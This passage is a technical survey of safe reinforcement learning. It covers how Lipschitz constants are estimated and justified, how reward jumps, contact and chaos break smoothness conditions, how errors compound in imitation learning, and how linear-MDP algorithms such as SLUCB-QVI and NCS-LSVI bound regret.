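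Delgrange and colleagues also bound how much states with similar features can differ in value. This bound holds with a given probability over the states the old policy visits, so it can fail for a rare but dangerous state.

Their first experiment uses a maze with two corridors. The learner enters the top one with probability 0.8 and the bottom one with probability 0.2, and earns 1 for each of five moves to the right. In the last cell of either corridor it can move up instead, which earns about 5.3 in the top corridor and about −47 in the bottom one. These two cells look equivalent to a learner that always moves right, but it can do better only if they have different features.

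The standard algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimisation) gave the two cells the same features and always moved right, for a median return of about 4.8 over ten runs. Deep SPI gave them different features and moved up only in the top corridor, for a median return of about 8 over ten runs. The experiment shows that prediction losses combined with limited updates can prevent an algorithm from harmfully giving two cells the same features. It did not include DeepMDP, so it does not show whether the prediction losses alone would have been enough.

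The second experiment used Atari games, with eight runs per game and added randomness. Deep SPI scored higher overall than PPO and a version of PPO with the DeepMDP losses. Its transition loss was on average 0.138 lower than DeepMDP's (95% confidence interval 0.059 to 0.223), while the reward losses did not differ significantly. A Deep SPI run took about 62 minutes, compared with 17 for PPO. The Atari settings let action probabilities change by about 10% before further change stopped improving the training objective. The theorem allows only 1% at γ = 0.99, so it does not cover these runs. In the maze experiment, Delgrange and colleagues set the limit according to the theory.

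Their method is also hard to combine with an instantaneous hard constraint. An update can never give a positive probability to an action that the old policy ruled out, so a policy that starts with only safe actions stays safe but never adds actions that are certified later. To guarantee convergence to the best policy, Delgrange and colleagues require an initial policy that gives every action a positive probability, which a hard constraint forbids. In the maze, too, the learner can only observe the penalty in the bottom corridor by incurring it.

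### Estimating a constant from data

Once the features are fixed, the simplest way to estimate a Lipschitz constant is to divide the difference in outcome by the distance between feature vectors for every pair of data points, and take the largest result. If the measurements are exact, this estimate cannot exceed the true constant, but it can be much too low. Suppose a reward is flat except for a linear rise of 0.3 between x = 0.6 and x = 0.7. The true constant is 0.3 / 0.1 = 3, but samples at x = 0.5 and x = 0.75 give an estimate of only 0.3 / 0.25 = 1.2.

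Sampling every 0.05 would always put at least two points on this rise, which is enough to measure its slope of 3. But to choose that spacing, the designer must already know that no rise is narrower than 0.1. The number of samples also grows quickly with the number of features. At this spacing, one feature between 0 and 1 needs 21 samples, and four such features need 194,481.

Noise causes the opposite error. If each reading can be off by 0.02 in either direction, two readings of a perfectly flat function can differ by 0.04. At points 0.01 apart, that is a false slope of 4. At points 0.2 apart, the same noise adds at most 0.2. Subtracting the largest possible noise before dividing corrects this:

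slope = (difference between the readings − 0.04) / distance.

The true constant is at least as large as any slope calculated this way. For readings at 0.6 and 0.7 in the example, the corrected slope lies between 2.2 and 3.0. If the noise has no known maximum, the designer can average repeated readings and subtract a confidence width instead.

Extreme-value methods try to estimate how much steeper the function could be than the data show. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* describes one that estimates the Lipschitz constant of the transitions from data collected beforehand. The designer draws a batch of random pairs of recorded transitions and, for each pair, divides the distance between the next states by the distance between the original states and actions. After many batches, the designer fits a reverse Weibull distribution to the largest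 ratio from each batch and uses the distribution's upper limit as the estimate of the constant.

The fit uses how the maxima cluster near their upper end, so its estimate can exceed every slope in the data. But all batches come from the same recorded data. If those data contain no slope above 1.2, the fit cannot detect a slope of 3 in a region they don't cover. Uncorrected noise can also badly distort the estimate, because the largest ratios often come from points that are very close together.

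No method can give an upper confidence bound on the Lipschitz constant from incomplete data alone, because the function could always rise more steeply between two samples. *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (Keslin, 2026) concerns a lower bound, despite its title. For each candidate constant, the method finds the function with that constant that best fits the average readings. It rejects the candidate if noise cannot explain the gap between this function and the data. The bound is the smallest candidate it does not reject.

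Keslin proves that this bound approaches the true constant as the number of sampled points grows. The proof assumes normally distributed noise, more than three readings at each point, and points drawn independently from a fixed distribution. A safe learner violates the last assumption because it chooses each point based on earlier readings and avoids part of the domain.

Keslin also suggests lowering the confidence level so that the estimate exceeds the true constant more often. This does not produce a reliable upper bound. A lower bound with 95% confidence exceeds the true constant at most 5% of the time, and one with 10% confidence does so at most 90% of the time, but nothing guarantees that the 10% bound reaches that maximum.

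### The data come from the wrong place

A safe learner measures the cost only inside the certified set, but it needs the Lipschitz constant to decide which points outside the set are safe. More data from inside the set cannot show how steeply the cost rises outside it. Suppose the safety cost at speed x is 0.2 + 0.6x up to x = 0.6 and then rises with a slope of 3 until x = 0.7. If the learner has certified every speed up to 0.6, its data show a slope of 0.6 everywhere. The cost at x = 0.6 is 0.56, which is 0.24 below the limit of 0.8. With L = 0.6, the distance rule extends the certified set by 0.24 / 0.6 = 0.4, to x = 1, but the true cost crosses the limit at x = 0.68.

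Doubling the estimate is not enough here, because L = 1.2 still certifies speeds up to 0.8. The learner would need five times the largest slope it has seen, and it cannot tell from its data whether the right factor is two, five or twenty.

The problem is less severe for the reward constant in the setting of Shi and colleagues, because the learner knows the reward function in advance and the designer can calculate its slope everywhere without running the machine. The transition constant is harder to determine because it applies to all safe pairs, including those the learner has not yet certified. But Shi and colleagues do not use δ to certify actions, so an error in it reduces reward without affecting safety.

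### Where recent methods get their bounds

*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) presents LoSBO, a safe Bayesian optimisation algorithm in the same family as SafeOpt. LoSBO may use a Gaussian process to choose what to try, but it determines what is safe using only a known Lipschitz constant and a known maximum noise. The Lipschitz constant can come from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation, and practitioners have to judge case by case whether to trust it.

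*Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025) extends LoSBO to several constraints, each with its own constant. It suggests estimating the constants from simulations or from a sensitivity analysis, which varies the settings and records how much each constraint changes. Separate constants can avoid a lot of unnecessary caution. If two constraints have constants of 0.5 and 3, using 3 for both would reduce the certified distance for the first to a sixth of what its own constant allows. For future work, Murali and colleagues similarly propose using different constants in different regions.

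These methods replace an assumption that is harder to check. Many guarantees for Gaussian processes need a bound on the function's norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, an abstract measure of its complexity. Baumann and colleagues argue that a Lipschitz constant is more intuitive. An engineer can estimate how fast a temperature may rise per unit of speed, for example, though the estimate may still be wrong.

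A Gaussian process can also supply a Lipschitz constant, though *Maximally Robust Satisficing Bayesian Optimization* (2026) says this is not easy. The process describes many possible functions, each with its own constant, so any bound holds only with a chosen probability. The bound also depends on the kernel, the number of inputs and the size of the domain. The guarantee assumes that the true function is a typical draw from the process. With a kernel that fits smooth readings at low speeds, the process would assign a very low probability to a sudden rise at 0.6, which repeats the extrapolation error in another form.

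In that paper's experiments, an infinite constant, which amounts to assuming nothing, did almost as well in the search as a carefully chosen finite one, which helped slightly in the early stages. A learner that relies on the distance rule cannot use an infinite L, because it would then certify nothing beyond the states it already knows.

For learned dynamics, *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* treats the Lipschitz constant as critical prior knowledge. Neither its extreme-value method nor Deep SPI bounds the constant from above in unvisited parts of the real environment, so that bound has to come from outside the learning data.

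### How to defend a chosen constant

Someone who has to justify a constant for a real machine could proceed in this order:

1. State which function the constant describes, how the distance is measured and which region it covers. If the constant certifies actions, the region must extend beyond the expected safety boundary.
2. Search existing data for pairs with nearly equal feature vectors but different rewards, safety costs or next states. If noise cannot explain the difference, add or rescale features before going on.
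3. Derive an upper bound from physical limits, such as maximum torque and minimum mass, or from a simulator that includes the dangerous region. Use the worst plausible values of friction, load and wear.
4. Calculate the largest noise-corrected slope from all available data. If it exceeds the derived bound, the derivation, the noise limit or the simulator is wrong, and adding a safety factor will not repair it.
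5. Choose a constant at or above the derived bound. Record the assumption that would make it too low, such as a sudden rise that the simulator leaves out.
6. Run the learner in simulation with the chosen constant, half of it and twice it. Count the violations and the reward lost in each case.
7. Keep calculating the corrected slope while the real machine learns. If it ever exceeds the chosen constant, return to the seed behaviour and withdraw every certificate that relied on that constant.

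## How each half of the condition fails

Shi and colleagues warn that regret could grow in proportion to the number of steps if either half of their condition fails, but they give no worked example. In the speed example, a jump in rewards or transitions causes such growth only if it lies exactly at the cost limit.

### A bonus at the limit

Suppose the machine's reward is 0.2 + 0.3x at every speed x below 1, and a bonus raises it to 0.8 at full speed, x = 1. Each episode has one step, and the safety cost is still 0.2 + 0.6x. Although the bonus is known, the learner never receives it, because it never certifies a speed exactly at the limit. Even as its speed approaches 1, its reward stays more than 0.3 below the full-speed reward in every episode, which adds up to more than 3,000 over 10,000 episodes.

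No other safe algorithm can avoid this loss. If the slope of the cost is even slightly above 0.6, x = 1 is unsafe. At a slope of 0.6001, for example, its cost is 0.8001. An algorithm that is safe with probability 1 − p for every possible slope must therefore avoid x = 1 with at least that probability whenever the slope is above 0.6. As the slope approaches 0.6, noisy readings from any fixed number of episodes become indistinguishable from readings at 0.6. So the algorithm must also avoid x = 1 with probability at least 1 − p when the slope is exactly 0.6, and its expected regret grows by at least 0.3(1 − p) per episode.

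A steep rise is less harmful than a jump. If the reward climbs from about 0.5 to 0.8 between x = 0.99 and x = 1, its slope is about 30, far too steep for the condition. But each small step toward x = 1 now increases the learner's reward. Its loss is 0.15 at x = 0.995 and 0.03 at x = 0.999, so its average loss still goes to zero, but more slowly.

### A threshold between two futures

In their sketch for transitions, Shi and colleagues describe a learner that has learned the optimal decision at one step but is still far from the optimum later. In a deterministic task, this can happen to a learner whose action is only close to optimal, but not to one that takes exactly the optimal action, because the same action leads to the same next state.

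Suppose each episode has 10 steps and the first step has the original reward, 0.2 + 0.6x. Any x below a threshold t leads to the seed's future, which gives a reward of 0.2 at each of the nine later steps. Any x at or above t leads to the optimum's future, which gives 0.8 at each of those steps. To isolate the effect of the threshold, suppose the learner already knows that both futures are safe, so only the loss at the first step holds it back.

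With t = 0.95, a learner that plays x = 0.9 earns 0.74 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.54 per episode, while the best safe policy earns 8. Only 0.06 of the 5.46 difference arises at the first step. LSVI-NEW requires the possible next states of every action in advance, so the threshold's location may be available to the learner, but it still has to certify x = t before it can cross.

If the slope estimate is correct and has width w, the learner certifies t once 0.2 + (0.6 + w)t is at most 0.8, which means

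w ≤ 0.6 · (1/t − 1).

If the width shrinks as c/√k after k episodes, the learner needs about 1,000c² episodes for t = 0.95 and 27,000c² for t = 0.99. When the learner plays speeds near 1, c is close to the factor β in the confidence width. The table uses c = 2.

| Threshold t | Width needed | Episodes until the learner certifies t | Least reward lost by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 11 | 60 |
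| 0.9 | 0.067 | 900 | 4,900 |
| 0.95 | 0.032 | 4,000 | 22,000 |
| 0.99 | 0.0061 | 109,000 | 590,000 |
| 1 | 0 | never | grows by 5.4 per episode |

Once the learner has certified t = 0.95, it earns at least 7.97 per episode and loses at most 0.03. A jump away from the limit therefore delays the learner for only a finite time, but a jump exactly at the limit causes linear regret.

The delay can still be longer than the whole run. Halving the distance between t and 1 roughly quadruples the delay, and with 10,000 episodes and c = 2, the learner never crosses any threshold above about 0.968. For any number of episodes, there is some threshold below 1 that the learner does not cross during the run. Its regret is sublinear in each task with t below 1, but no single sublinear bound covers all of these tasks.

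Shi and colleagues' condition excludes every threshold in the table, because no finite Lipschitz constant can bound a jump. But sublinear regret in these examples requires only that rewards and futures change gradually as certified choices approach the optimum. Jumps elsewhere in the safe region do less harm, and the learner loses only about 11 episodes to the threshold at 0.5.

With LSVI-NEW, these failures only reduce reward. The method of Bıyık and colleagues uses a transition constant to certify actions, so an unexpected jump can also take the learner out of the safe set.

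### Differences that grow a little at each step

Transitions can also separate similar choices without any jump. If differences grow by a factor of 1.2 per step, a difference of 0.01 becomes about 0.38 after 20 steps. With a factor of 0.9, the same difference shrinks to about 0.0012. A raw constant of 1.2 permits such growth but does not prove that it occurs, because the constant describes the worst pair at each step, and the worst pairs at different steps need not lie on the same path.

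Control theorists say that a system contracts if differences between its trajectories shrink over time. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, use a version of this idea called exponential incremental input-to-state stability. It requires constants C ≥ 1 and ρ between 0 and 1 such that any two trajectories satisfy

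‖x_t − x′_t‖ ≤ C · ρ^(t−1) · ‖x₁ − x′₁‖ + C · Σ ρ^(t−1−k) · ‖u_k − u′_k‖.

Here x_t and x′_t are the states at step t, u_k and u′_k are the actions at step k, and the sum runs over all steps before t. The first term covers the effect of the initial difference between the states, and the second adds up the effects of taking different actions. Each of these effects fades with time, though the constant C allows it to grow temporarily. Suppose C = 3, ρ = 0.9, and two runs start in the same state but differ by 0.01 in every action. Their states then never differ by more than 3 × 0.01 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.3.

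Contraction does not guarantee that the condition of Shi and colleagues holds. If speed x leads to a second-step feature y = x²/4, every difference shrinks to at most half its size, but normalising cancels the factor of 1/4, so δ would have to be 2, as for y = x². Normalising can also cancel growth, but not indefinitely, because feature vectors have a maximum length and so the distance between the optimal pair and the seed pair cannot keep doubling. Once that distance stops growing, any further growth in smaller distances breaks the condition.

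### Contact and collision

Physical contact resembles the threshold example. A cube landing on one corner tips left or right depending on which side of the corner its centre of mass lies, so a tiny difference in angle can decide where it comes to rest. Parmar, Halm and Posa (2021) studied this in *Fundamental Challenges in Deep Learning for Stiff Contact Dynamics*, using simulated tosses of a 10-centimetre cube. They varied only the contact stiffness, with 10,000 training tosses at each of three settings, and added measurement noise of about a millimetre and a degree.

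They first ran the exact simulator from the noisy measurements, which separates the effect of the physics from errors in learning. Its average squared error in predicting the next velocity was 0.0836 with the stiffest contact, 26 times the 0.0032 with the softest. Over 50 steps, about a third of a second, the average position error was 4.3% of the cube's width with the stiffest contact and 2.9% with the softest. Stiffness made the motion at impact much harder to predict but had a smaller effect on the average path. Averages can hide the few tosses that land close to a tipping point, which are the ones that break a Lipschitz condition.

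Over 50-step paths, the neural networks' errors were at least ten times as large as the exact simulator's. Networks trained on 5,000 tosses with the stiffest contact predicted these paths less accurately than networks trained on 50 tosses with the softest. Parmar and colleagues attribute part of this to neural networks' tendency to fit smooth curves. This is dangerous for a designer who takes a Lipschitz constant from a learned model, because the model smooths out the jump and makes the constant too small.

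Real contact is probably closer to a true jump than any of these settings. Even with the stiffest setting, which is comparable to the default in the widely used simulator MuJoCo, the cube sank 12 millimetres into the ground, whereas real objects usually deform too little to see. A constant measured in a simulator with default contacts may therefore be much too low for the real machine.

Better features can help a model locate the jump. *ContactNets* (Pfrommer, Halm and Posa, 2020) learns smooth quantities, such as the distance between two bodies, and derives the sudden effects of contact from them. Trained on 60 seconds of real-world data, it predicted realistic impacts and sticking. *Contact-Aware Neural Dynamics* (2026) reports that explicit contact information reduced trajectory errors and made predictions over many steps more stable, both in simulation and on real manipulation tasks.

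Accurate predictions do not make the transitions Lipschitz, though, because the states on either side of a tipping point still have different futures. A designer could put the two sides far apart in feature space by adding a feature that is 1 during contact and 0 otherwise. But with no values between 0 and 1, the available choices may no longer satisfy star convexity, and the learner may be unable to cross from one side to the other.

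### Chaotic systems

In a chaotic system, almost identical starting points lead to very different paths, although the paths stay within a limited region. The usual measure is the Lyapunov exponent λ, the average rate at which a tiny difference grows. After t steps, the difference is about e^(λt) times its original size, so growth by a factor of 1.2 per step corresponds to a λ of about 0.18. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes 1/λ, the Lyapunov time, as the horizon beyond which predictions of the state become effectively meaningless. Here it is about 5.5 steps, but this is a rough guide because the usable horizon also depends on precision. At the same growth rate, a difference of 0.0001 takes about 50 steps to reach 1.

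Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured these exponents in seven simulated control tasks with no randomness. They trained policies with SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3, using three random seeds for each algorithm on each task. They then tracked small disturbances of the state for 1,000 steps from 20 starting states. In one walking task, changing the starting torso angle by 0.0005 degrees made the runs diverge significantly after about 50 steps and produced quite different total rewards.

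All three algorithms produced chaotic behaviour in the four walking and running tasks. In three simpler tasks, differences shrank under SAC and TD3 but grew slowly under Dreamer V3. When the controller took no action, the largest exponent was 0 in every task, so differences neither grew nor shrank exponentially. The chaos therefore came from the combination of the policy and the environment. Young and Pugeault reduced the chaos in Dreamer V3 by adding a training penalty for predicted divergence between nearby states.

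If the transition inequality requires every descendant under a given policy to stay close, the chaotic walking policies fail it. If it requires only that some safe continuation stays close, a less chaotic policy in the same environment might satisfy it. The experiments show that common training methods often find chaotic policies, but they don't show that the tasks require such policies.

Chaos can also make the value of a policy extremely rough. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, studied tasks without a final step, where a discount factor γ reduces the weight of later costs. Differences grow by e^λ per step while their weight shrinks by γ. If λ is below −log γ, the shrinking wins and the value function is Lipschitz. If λ is above it, Wang and colleagues can guarantee only a weaker property called Hölder continuity, in which values at distance d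 differ by at most a constant times d^α, with

α = −log γ / λ.

For γ = 0.99, the border is at a growth factor of about 1.01 per step, which is also the limit that Gelada and colleagues set for their learned transitions. At a growth factor of 1.2, α is 0.055, and halving the guaranteed bound on the difference in value would require starting points about 290,000 times closer together.

A simple example from Wang and colleagues shows that this bound can be tight even without chaos. The state is a number between −1 and 1, the cost is its absolute value, and each step multiplies the state by a fixed factor until it reaches the edge. If the factor is 1.2, each transition has a Lipschitz constant of only 1.2. A run that starts at 0 stays there and has a total cost of 0, but a run that starts at 0.001 reaches the edge after 38 steps and incurs a cost of 1 per step from then on, for a discounted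 total of at least 68.

In tasks with a fixed number of steps, like those of Shi and colleagues, the value stays smooth if the dynamics and costs are smooth. But smoothness helps little if the Lipschitz constant is very large. If a difference grows by a factor of 1.2 per step, it becomes about 7,600 times larger between the first and last steps of a 50-step episode.

Wang and colleagues also tested how smoothly total cost changes with a policy's parameters. They sampled policies around a starting point and compared the spread of the parameters with the variance of the cost. For a smooth function, reducing the spread tenfold should reduce the variance about a hundredfold, a slope of 2 on logarithmic axes. The slope for an inverted pendulum was 1.98. For the acrobot, a chaotic two-link pendulum, they estimated a Hölder exponent of about 0.43, at which the variance would fall only about sevenfold.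 For a hopping robot, the slope was also far below 2, and the cost became rougher as they raised γ from 0.8 to 0.99. These tests changed a whole policy rather than a single state-action pair, but the growth of small differences causes the roughness in both cases.

### Compounding errors in imitation

Learning from demonstrations also tests whether staying close at each step is enough. In behaviour cloning, a program learns to predict an expert's actions from recorded examples. Small errors take it to states the expert never visited, where its predictions may be worse. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that the ratio of the resulting error to the error on the expert's data can grow exponentially with the number of steps. This can happen even when the expert and the environment are smooth, and differences between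 states shrink exponentially over time both with the expert in control and with no control.

The proof uses two possible environments, each with its own expert. Each expert stabilises its own environment but would destabilise the other, and the demonstrations do not show which environment is real. Taking no action would be stable in both but would not imitate the expert. A smooth, deterministic imitator that copies the expert well therefore makes small errors grow in one of the environments. As in the walking tasks, the policy makes errors grow where they would shrink if it took no action.

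Simchowitz and colleagues tested several methods on a system built this way, in which the expert never moves in one particular direction. Ordinary behaviour cloning kept drifting in that direction. A diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise, drifted less, and playing its predictions in blocks of four or eight actions reduced the drift further. Taking random actions, or none, caused larger errors at first but did better than all the learned policies in the long run, because the errors did not accumulate.

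The theorem covers imitators that cannot interact with the environment, so it does not apply directly to a safe learner, which can detect drift and collect new data. If the environment may be unstable, however, Simchowitz and colleagues show that no method that learns from demonstrations alone can avoid exponential error growth. Their lower bound also does not apply when the demonstrations are spread out enough to cover the states that small errors lead to.

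Zhang and colleagues offer a remedy for each case. If the environment meets their definition of stability without feedback, executing sufficiently long blocks of actions before observing the state again keeps errors from growing exponentially. If it does not, adding noise to the expert's actions during recording gives the learner examples of how to recover. They argue that many robots meet the definition because a low-level controller keeps steering the arm towards its target position.

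Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, tested this assumption in twelve simulated manipulation tasks. Goyal disturbed one action by about as much as a trained policy typically errs, replayed the following actions unchanged, and fitted a growth rate to the distance between the disturbed and undisturbed runs. A state counted as stable if the distance would at least halve over 24 steps at the fitted rate, and as unstable if it would at least double. In both cases, the results of eight repetitions also had to be consistent enough about whether the distance shrank or grew. Most states were neither stable nor unstable. Depending on the task and the source of the states, 0% to 5.5% were stable and 3% to 31% were unstable.

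The result depended heavily on how long Goyal followed the disturbance. In demonstrations of lifting an object, 21.1% of states were unstable over 24 steps, but 69.7% of the same states were unstable over 8 steps. The distance rose quickly during the first few steps and then levelled off, so applying a short-term growth rate to a long episode would exaggerate the danger. For lifting, the median rate over 8 steps, measured on actions planned by the policy, was 0.090 per step. At that rate, a difference would grow 8.7-fold over 24 steps. The median rate over 24 steps, measured on human demonstrations, was 0.015 per step, or 1.4-fold growth.

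Letting the policy choose a new action at every step often stopped the growth but almost never turned it into shrinkage. The measurements are evidence against assuming a single contraction rate for a whole task, but they do not show that most states are unstable. They may understate growth on real robots, because all twelve tasks run in MuJoCo, and Parmar and colleagues found its default contacts too soft.

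### Signs of each failure

If the reward has a jump, the slope between samples on either side of it keeps increasing as a practitioner takes them closer together. For a jump of 0.3, the slope is 3 when the samples are 0.1 apart, 6 at 0.05, and 30 at 0.01. With a steep but continuous rise, the slope stops increasing once the spacing is smaller than the width of the rise. Noise can look like a jump, so the practitioner should use noise-corrected slopes.

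Problems with transitions are easier to see in repeated runs from nearly identical starting points.

| What the practitioner sees | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| The largest noise-corrected reward slope keeps rising as samples get denser | A jump in reward | Find where it lies relative to the cost limit |
| Reward hardly improves as the certified set grows, then suddenly rises | A threshold in reward or transitions | Compare the rewards and next states just before and after the rise |
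| Nearly identical runs split into separate groups | Contact or another threshold | Look for a collision, or a change in what touches what, at the moment of the split |
| The logarithm of the distance between runs rises along a straight line | Exponential growth | Repeat with another policy to see whether the policy causes it |
| The distance rises quickly and then levels off | Short-lived growth | Fit the rate over the full length of an episode |
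| The variance of the total reward falls much less than a hundredfold when the spread of policy parameters falls tenfold | A rough value function | Repeat with a shorter horizon or a lower discount factor |
| A learned model's test error stays well above its training error despite much more data | Stiff contact or a jump | Plot the errors by state to see where they concentrate |

A robot can sometimes recognise risky states in advance. Goyal trained predictors on camera images and joint readings to distinguish states where disturbances grow from those where they shrink. On demonstrations and recorded policy runs, the predictors scored between 0.63 and 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They were much less accurate at predicting the rate of growth, so they are better suited to flagging states for closer testing than to supplying a constant.

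Most of these checks require disturbing the machine on purpose, which on real hardware is possible only within the certified set. A simulator can search beyond it, but the practitioner should repeat the search with stiffer contacts and smaller time steps. If the estimated constant keeps rising as the contacts get stiffer, the value from the default setting depends more on the simulator than on the machine.

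## What can replace the condition

Shi and colleagues write that sublinear regret requires their Lipschitz condition. A counterexample shows that this claim is too strong, although a safe learner does need some limit on how suddenly reward can change near the best safe behaviour. Several methods get that limit from a linear model of rewards and transitions. Others accept some violations, predict safety from features sensed at a distance, or ask a mentor what to do.

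### Whether the condition is necessary

The claim that the condition is required rests on two informal arguments, one for each half of the condition. If Shi and colleagues worked these out in detail, they would show that some tasks that don't meet the condition are impossible to learn safely. To prove the claim, they would have to show this for every such task.

A proof of this kind usually compares two tasks that a safe learner can hardly tell apart. The best safe choice in the first task must be unsafe in the second, and every choice that is safe in both must earn less in the first task than that best choice, by at least a fixed amount. A learner that is safe in both tasks then loses at least that amount in almost every episode of the first. The bonus at exactly the cost limit creates this situation, with a loss of at least 0.3. But if the reward approaches its maximum without a jump, the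 learner can make the loss arbitrarily small by moving closer to the limit, and the proof fails.

A learner can have sublinear regret even when the reward is infinitely steep at the optimum. Suppose the reward for speed x is 0.8 − 0.6√(1 − x), in a task with one step per episode. Like the original straight-line reward, it is 0.2 at the seed and 0.8 at the optimum. But it rises by 0.06 between x = 0.99 and x = 1, a slope of 6, and by 0.006 between x = 0.9999 and x = 1, a slope of 60. The slope grows without limit as x approaches 1, so no finite Lipschitz constant bounds it, and the reward half of the condition fails for every δ. Now let the confidence width on the slope of the safety cost be 2/√k after k episodes, and let the learner always play the highest speed it has certified. It loses about 0.11 per episode after 10,000 episodes and about 0.035 after a million, compared with about 0.019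 and 0.002 under the straight-line reward. Learning is slower with the steep reward, but regret over K episodes still grows only roughly as K^(3/4).

The transition half of the condition is also stronger than necessary in simple cases, as the variant with y = x² showed. A weaker condition would limit only how much reward the learner loses, now and later, by making a safe choice near the optimal one. The limit could be any function that goes to zero with the distance between the two choices, but it would have to be the same for every task the guarantee covers. Otherwise the tasks could include thresholds ever closer to the cost limit, and no single sublinear bound would hold for all of them. The regret proof for LSVI-NEW uses δ, so this weaker condition would need a new proof.

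Shi and colleagues do prove a lower bound on regret, but it contains no Lipschitz constant. If there are enough episodes, the worst-case regret of any safe algorithm is at least the larger of

dH√K / (16√2) and H / (24 · margin²),

where d is the number of features. The margin here is the gap between the cost limit and the highest seed cost at any step of the episode, minus an allowance for differences in cost between possible next states. With ten steps per episode, the second term is about 1.2 for a margin of 0.6 and about 116 for a margin of 0.06.

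Their conclusion that regret has to depend on the margin holds only early on, because the lower bound's second term does not grow with K. With two features and a margin of 0.06, the first term exceeds the second after about 17,000 episodes, and the lower bound then stops depending on the margin. However, their upper bound on the regret of LSVI-NEW, which is of order dH³√(dK) / margin up to logarithmic factors, depends on the margin no matter how long the learner runs.

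### How a linear model limits the loss

SLUCB-QVI, Amani and colleagues' algorithm for tasks where only actions can be unsafe, assumes a linear Markov decision process instead of a separate Lipschitz condition. In this model, rewards, costs and transition probabilities are all linear in the features of the state-action pair. The algorithm also requires a known safe action in every state.

This model implies smoothness. The usual version limits the length of the reward's weight vector to √d, so the reward's raw Lipschitz constant is at most √d. The expected total reward under any fixed policy is also linear in the features of the first state-action pair, so pairs with similar features have similar long-term values.

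Star convexity then ensures that the learner has a good action available near the best one. Suppose it has not yet certified the best action, with feature vector φ⋆, but has certified the mixture 0.9φ⋆ + 0.1φ⁰, where φ⁰ belongs to the seed action. Because transition probabilities are linear in the features, the mixture gives the same distribution over next states as choosing the best action with probability 0.9 and the seed action with probability 0.1. Rewards are never negative, so if the learner acts optimally afterwards, the mixture is worth at least 90% as much as the best action. This holds however much the outcomes of the two actions differ, because the worse outcome occurs only 10% of the time.

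The weight on the best action approaches 1 as the learner collects data. If the upper bound on the best action's cost exceeds the true cost by at most e, the learner can certify a weight of at least

margin / (margin + e).

With a margin of 0.6 and e = 0.06, this is about 0.91.

The bonus at full speed does not fit these assumptions. A reward that is linear in (1, x) cannot jump, so the designer would have to add a third feature that is 1 at x = 1 and 0 at every other speed. The vectors between (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1) would then be unavailable, which violates star convexity. Shi and colleagues also assume star convexity, but they need a separate assumption about rewards because they allow any known reward function with values between 0 and 1.

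Roknilamouki and colleagues found and corrected an error in the original regret proof for SLUCB-QVI. The learner estimates future values from the same data that shaped its earlier choices, so ordinary confidence intervals do not apply. The standard solution is to prove a bound for every value function the algorithm could produce. There are infinitely many, so the proof uses a cover, a finite set that contains a close match for each one. The bound loosens with the logarithm of the cover's size.

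Amani and colleagues took the size of the cover from reinforcement learning without constraints, where the learner always maximises over the same actions, so a small change in the estimated values changes the maximum only slightly. A safe learner maximises over certified actions, and new data also change which actions are certified. Roknilamouki and colleagues show that star convexity keeps the effect of this second change small. If the estimated safety parameters change by Δ, every previously certified action has a counterpart that is still certified. This counterpart lies between the action and the seed, and its distance from the seed is at least margin / (margin + Δ) times the original distance.

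The correction adds the margin to a logarithm in the exploration bonus. With two features, 10,000 episodes, a margin of 0.6 and a failure probability of 0.05, this increases one factor of the bonus by about 2%, if its unspecified constant stays the same. The safety guarantee doesn't depend on the cover, so the error doesn't affect it.

### When some choices are unavailable

Without star convexity, a small change in the safety estimate can cause a large change in the best allowed reward. Roknilamouki and colleagues illustrate this with states numbered 1, 2, 3, and so on. In each state s, the learner picks an action a between 0 and 1/3 or between 2/3 and 1, earns a, and must keep γ · s · a within a limit, where γ is the safety estimate. If the limit is 0.6, the action 2/3 is allowed in state 1 only if γ is at most 0.9, and in state 2 only if γ is at most 0.45. When γ rises just past one of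 these values, the best allowed reward in that state drops from 2/3 to 1/3.

Since every state has its own critical value, the cover needs at least as many functions as there are states. With infinitely many states, the usual regret proof fails without another assumption, but this does not show that regret must be linear.

Their replacement for star convexity, the Local Point Assumption, has two parts:

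- Every feature vector within a distance ε of the seed vector is available, as long as it lies in the hyperplane that contains all the feature vectors of the task.
- If a safe action's cost is within ι of the limit, the learner can also move from it towards the seed in a straight line, at least until the cost is ι below the limit.

The available actions can have any structure in between. A machine that can run at speeds from −0.1 to 0.1 and from 0.9 to 1 satisfies the assumption with ε = 0.1 and ι = 0.06, even though it has no speeds between 0.1 and 0.9. The original machine, with all speeds from 0 to 1, is star-convex but fails the first part of the assumption because it has no speeds just below the seed. So neither assumption is weaker than the other, as Roknilamouki and colleagues point out.

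The formal setup also requires costs between 0 and 1 and a seed cost of exactly 0. This conflicts with the first part, because a linear cost that rises in one direction from the seed falls below 0 in the opposite direction. Allowing costs slightly below the seed's would resolve the conflict.

The algorithm NCS-LSVI (Non-Convex Safe Least Squares Value Iteration) first picks random actions at distance ε from the seed. These are safe because ε is small enough that the cost cannot rise by more than the margin over that distance. By the end of this phase, with high probability, the learner has certified as safe every action whose cost is at least ι below the limit. Small changes in the estimate can then affect only actions near the limit, where the second part of the assumption guarantees close substitutes. After this phase, NCS-LSVI works much like SLUCB-QVI, with regret of order √K plus the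 loss from the first phase.

The first phase can be extremely long. With two features, ε = 0.1, ι = 0.06, a noise level of 0.1, a failure probability of 0.05 and ten million episodes of ten steps, the theorem requires about 7.7 million episodes of random exploration near the seed.

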